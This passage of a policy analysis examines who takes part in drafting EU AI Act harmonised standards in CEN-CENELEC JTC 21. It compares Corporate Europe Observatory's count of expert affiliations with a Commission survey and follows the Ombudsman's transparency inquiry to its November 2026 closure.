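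Other parts of the proposal could make participation harder. The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, and to let interim documents support conformity before the full standard is ready. A group with one part-time expert would have less time to react, and a text might start to matter in practice before the group had commented on it. The Commission could also send requests to standards organisations other than the three official ones (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI), which would give small groups more committees to follow.

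ANEC and BEUC asked for much more in their 2024 proposal for a "Standardisation Governance Act". They wanted national standards bodies to admit civil society groups free of charge, and each country to choose and fund a consumer organisation for the work. At European level, the recognised organisations would have the right to chair technical committees. The Commission could also name further groups in a standardisation request, and these would have free access to the work as long as they contributed. Naming groups in each request seems more practical than Galvagna's permanent categories, since a request on hiring tools could name different groups from one on exam software.

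ANEC and BEUC also wanted checks before and after standards are drafted. Before drafting, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would assess whether a planned law was precise enough to rely on standards. A new Standardisation Scrutiny Board would replace the outside consultants. It would include fundamental rights experts, publish its assessments, and be able to object if one company had too much influence on the drafting. The two groups note that only 27.58% of the consultants' assessments were positive between 2016 and 2020, so the existing system was producing many texts that did not fit the law.

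The October proposal clearly meets one of their demands, free access to harmonised standards. The changes that EUbusiness describes include neither of the scrutiny boards nor a list of subjects that harmonised standards may not cover. ANEC and BEUC would stop harmonised standards from defining fundamental rights or covering matters for employers and unions to settle, which is close to the limit the ETUC wanted.

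SBS, the organisation for small firms, has different worries. In an October statement on EUbusiness, SBS and two business associations said that the proposal broadly keeps the current framework for inclusiveness. They warned that small firms could have a smaller role, because one passage seems to limit those firms' representatives to standards that the Commission has requested. They also feared that free access would use up money that now pays for their experts. SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's objectives and calls for stronger representation of small firms.

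If the same restriction applied to ANEC and the ETUC, they could continue their work on the AI Act standards, all of which the Commission requested, but they might lose support for work at ISO, where Saint-Aubin exerted some of his influence. ANEC and BEUC, by contrast, wanted public funding for groups to take part at international level.

Legal expertise can also come from outside civil society. The Commission's draft request of December 2022 required CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and to show in their final report that they had done so. In 2026 they reached an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises the EU institutions and member states. The agency knows the case law far better than a committee of engineers, but it has no power to set the thresholds that the Act leaves open.

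### Grants and a support hub

Galvagna also suggested funding individual experts. The Commission already paid for experts' time and travel through fellowships from StandICT.eu, a project that supports work on digital standards. The call for applications mentioned privacy and justice but not fundamental rights in general, and the website wrongly implied that the money was only for international work. She wanted the programme to correct this and accept a wider range of rights experts. Fellowships would suit groups that cannot meet the conditions for Annex III, though fellows would still need a national standards body to nominate them.

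Her third proposal was a hub that the Commission would run or fund. It would train newcomers, explain the technical content, and keep a few people in the process all the time to pass on the views of groups that could contribute only occasionally. Towers already worked this way, commenting when she had time on documents the ETUC sent her.

In 2025, ANEC's task force and training session did some of the work of such a hub for consumer experts and other groups. But the task force had money from a philanthropic fund, and Galvagna wanted something more permanent. Copyright is also an obstacle to a hub. ANEC and BEUC point out that it prevents experts from sharing drafts with outside groups before the public enquiry, so the experts can only ask those groups specific questions.

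### Common specifications and a benchmarking institute

The last two proposals deal with the gap. Galvagna suggested that the Commission use common specifications to settle what the standards left out, after consulting more widely than the standards bodies do. She did not assume this would be democratic, because although member states vote on such rules, the officials they send tend to come from trade and economy ministries.

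The final Act partly matches her idea. Under Article 41, the Commission must consult an advisory forum when it drafts common specifications, and the forum includes civil society and the Fundamental Rights Agency. But the Commission has no current plans to write any for AI, and its October proposal treats them as a fallback.

Many in the standards world want common specifications to remain a last resort, including SBS and allies such as ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, which warn of fragmentation. In its policy brief *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) would also limit them to exceptional cases, but like Galvagna, it asks for clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness in the drafting. A threshold for discrimination would arguably be an exceptional case, since the standards committee does not want to set one.

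The benchmarking institute would have taken on the questions that JTC 21 avoided, such as how to measure a risk to fundamental rights and how much risk is acceptable. Amendments proposed in the Parliament's industry committee would have had the AI Board design or house such a body, and Koene thought it could answer the more political questions. Article 15(2) of the final Act only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities, and does not provide for thresholds.

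## The complaint about who writes the AI standards

Galvagna had trouble finding interviewees in 2022 because nobody published the names of JTC 21's experts. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory tried to work out whose interests the experts represented and ran into the same problem. The committee's secretariat did not answer a request for a list. Many experts mention their role on LinkedIn, though, so the researchers searched the site for variations of "JTC21". They added people described as members in other users' posts, and a few more from sources such as conference speakers' profiles. They also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting.

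The search produced 143 names. Of these, 54 people worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 were in other categories.

The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every name. It saw no reason to think some kinds of expert were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems doubtful, because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee.

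The headcount also gives limited support to the report's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, and civil society had roughly as many representatives. The argument about Big Tech depends much more on the interviews.

### How a company can outweigh its numbers

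A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Several interviewees suspected that large companies also paid consultants to speak for them in countries where they had no office. In meetings, experts give only their name and country, so the others may not know who is paying them.

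The national bodies hold the votes, and industry is strongly represented in them too. Companies supplied more than half of the members of the French and British AI committees, and 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society had two of the 89 British members. It is hard to tell from these lists who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the committee and at most five wrote the standards.

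Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence it beforehand. The report also criticises Microsoft for hosting a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. This is weaker evidence, since the national body chooses the venue and the next plenary took place at a university in Bath.

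The companies did not always win. According to one expert, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The Commission found the international standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote a different one. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay, but they had no proof.

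### From the report to the Ombudsman

The European Commission answered the group's questions before publication. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the Commission accepted that industry supplied most of the participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also wrote that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it.

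Two of the group's representatives met Commission officials a week later. In May the group sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned. It also asked for documents showing the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which handles risk and quality management. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, before the Commission had replied to that request. In August the Commission's digital department said it held no such documents, and the group did not ask for a review of that answer.

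The complaint asked the Commission to do four things:

- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards
- ensure that consultants publicly declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- publish the minutes and working documents of the committee and its working groups
- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she took up one of the critics' main points, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She also found it difficult to reconcile the phrase "not responsible" with recent court judgments. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect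 several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

### Two counts of one committee

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and gave a different answer on membership than it had a year earlier. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee.

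| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Survey began March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 whom researchers found online | Experts who answered a questionnaire; number not given |
| Main result | 55% from corporations and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia and independents |
| Civil society alone | 9% | Not given |
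| Where the results are | Public report | Platform for committee participants |

Both counts could be accurate. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the online search missed at least 58 of them. If none of the missing experts worked for a company or a consultancy, the 78 who did would be under 40% of the committee. That is unlikely, but people from companies and consultancies could be a majority of the experts found on LinkedIn without being a majority of the committee.

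The survey could be just as unrepresentative. Experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. If only 70 experts replied, the 36 people from academia, think tanks and civil society whom the researchers had already found could have formed a majority.

The categories also differ. A self-employed consultant might choose "independent" in a questionnaire, while an outside researcher would list the same person under consultancies. If all 29 people in the report's other categories were officials or independents, they and the people from academia, think tanks and civil society would total 65 of the 143, still less than half. If seven of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent, the total would be 72, a narrow majority. Both headlines could then be true of the same 143 people. How consultants are classified matters because the complaint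 was partly about consultants whose clients nobody could identify.

Whichever count is more accurate, the survey result does not contradict the 9% figure for civil society, because the four merged categories could make up a majority even if consumer, worker and rights groups had very few experts. Despite its gaps, Corporate Europe Observatory's count is more useful for judging those groups' position, because the organisation reports a separate figure for them and explains how its researchers got it.

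The Commission's earlier statement that industry was in the majority was probably based on impressions from meetings. Officials could see the membership list, but it shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

### The inclusiveness task group and the funded organisations

SBS and the ETUC proposed the task group, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and an ANEC representative later became co-chair. The Commission, SBS, some civil society organisations and a few companies take part in its monthly meetings. The group helps to produce a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. After the survey, the group proposed several measures to make the work more inclusive, but these are on the same restricted platform as the survey results.

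The Commission also told the Ombudsman what the four Annex III organisations do in JTC 21 and how much EU money they receive in an average year.

| Organisation | Interest | Work in JTC 21 | Average yearly EU grants, all standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
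| ECOS | Environment | Mostly monitors | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups | €366,000 |

These sums cover all the organisations' work, not only AI. The EU supports the different interests unevenly. SBS receives about 39% of the total and the ETUC under 9%, although Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and consolidating feedback was a full-time job.

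The European Commission says EU grants cover most of what these organisations spend on standardisation, and that the grants grew between 2015 and 2023. It accepts that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills still cause difficulties, much as Galvagna's interviewees said.

The roles also differ in power. The working group that SBS convenes writes requirements. The task group led by the ETUC and ANEC does not, though it can propose ways to bring in more people. Consumers and workers therefore have more say over how the committee recruits than over what it decides, except where their experts persuade a working group.

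### What the confidentiality rules cover

Two rules keep outsiders from following the work. Under the internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should not leave the participating bodies. A code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, applies to the participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the Commission gave the Ombudsman, applies only when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and it allows participants to be named if they consent. This is similar to the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

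Some participants understand the code more broadly. A source at a non-profit organisation told the group that the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee. If this is a misunderstanding, CEN and CENELEC could clear it up without changing any rule.

### The two judgments and the status of drafts

The complaint relied on the Court of Justice's judgments in *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*. In the first, which arose from a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of crushed stone, the Court treated harmonised standards as EU law partly because the Commission keeps the process under control, including through "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

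In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to release four standards. The Commission said it needed to protect commercial interests. EU law allows a refusal on that ground unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Court found that there was. The Court also described the Commission's role in European standardisation as central.

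Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the Commission must make the drafting of the AI standards transparent. The group argued that the public should know who writes a standard if it is law and the Commission is central to making it.

The European Commission objected that the group had quoted its "not responsible" statement incompletely, but it accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail and to check the finished standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months, including on how they had helped affected groups take part.

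It did not change its position on access. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, because it does not regard them as law, and does not cover agendas or minutes either. It added that, unless there is an overriding public interest, it must refuse to release material if publication would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which get part of their income from selling standards.

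The Commission is right that the judgment concerned finished standards, but that does not rule out an overriding public interest in earlier documents. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

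The commercial argument is also stronger for a nearly finished draft, which might compete with the standard that CEN later sells, than for a list of the experts' employers, which nobody sells. Privacy, which the Commission had mentioned in January 2025, is a better reason to withhold names, but it would not prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing how many experts each company sends.

Requests also face a practical obstacle because the EU's access rules cover only documents that an institution holds. The Commission's digital department said it did not receive the minutes directly, but CEN and CENELEC upload them to the committee's platform, and several Commission officials have logins. CEN also reports that the Commission has permanent access to its draft standards. Neither judgment settled whether a login counts as holding a document. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss how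 the Commission would handle such requests and whether it could legally demand more openness from the standards bodies.

### Rules made for expert groups

The complaint's model was the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission explained in an earlier European Ombudsman inquiry that those rules call for agendas and minutes to be available in a public register.

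The Commission thinks the rules for expert groups are unsuitable for standards work. Members of these groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that this requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems from JTC 21 and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. It added that someone would first have to assess how publishing the membership or the documents would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

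This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but not a reason to reject the complaint's four main requests, none of which would exclude a provider. An engineer from a company that sells hiring tools could stay on the committee if her employer were made public, and a consultant could stay if he named his clients. Publishing minutes is harder, because companies might speak less openly about their products or move the real discussion out of the meeting.

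### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, according to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was also satisfied that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation.

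Anjinho made the finding on review early, with little practice to judge beyond the review of drafts in February 2025 and the case of EN 18286, the only AI Act standard that the Commission had cited. The drafts on risk management and bias, which involve the disputed choices about acceptable harm, had not yet reached the Commission for a final assessment.

The Ombudsman sided more with the complainant on transparency. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. The summary also mentions "a series of suggestions" from her but does not list them. She cannot force the Commission to follow suggestions.

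The Commission's standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on participation, and a future request could oblige them to publish the number of experts from each company and type of organisation. The regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would go further and require a public list of the stakeholders behind each standard. But the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and JTC 21 may finish many of its AI standards before they do.
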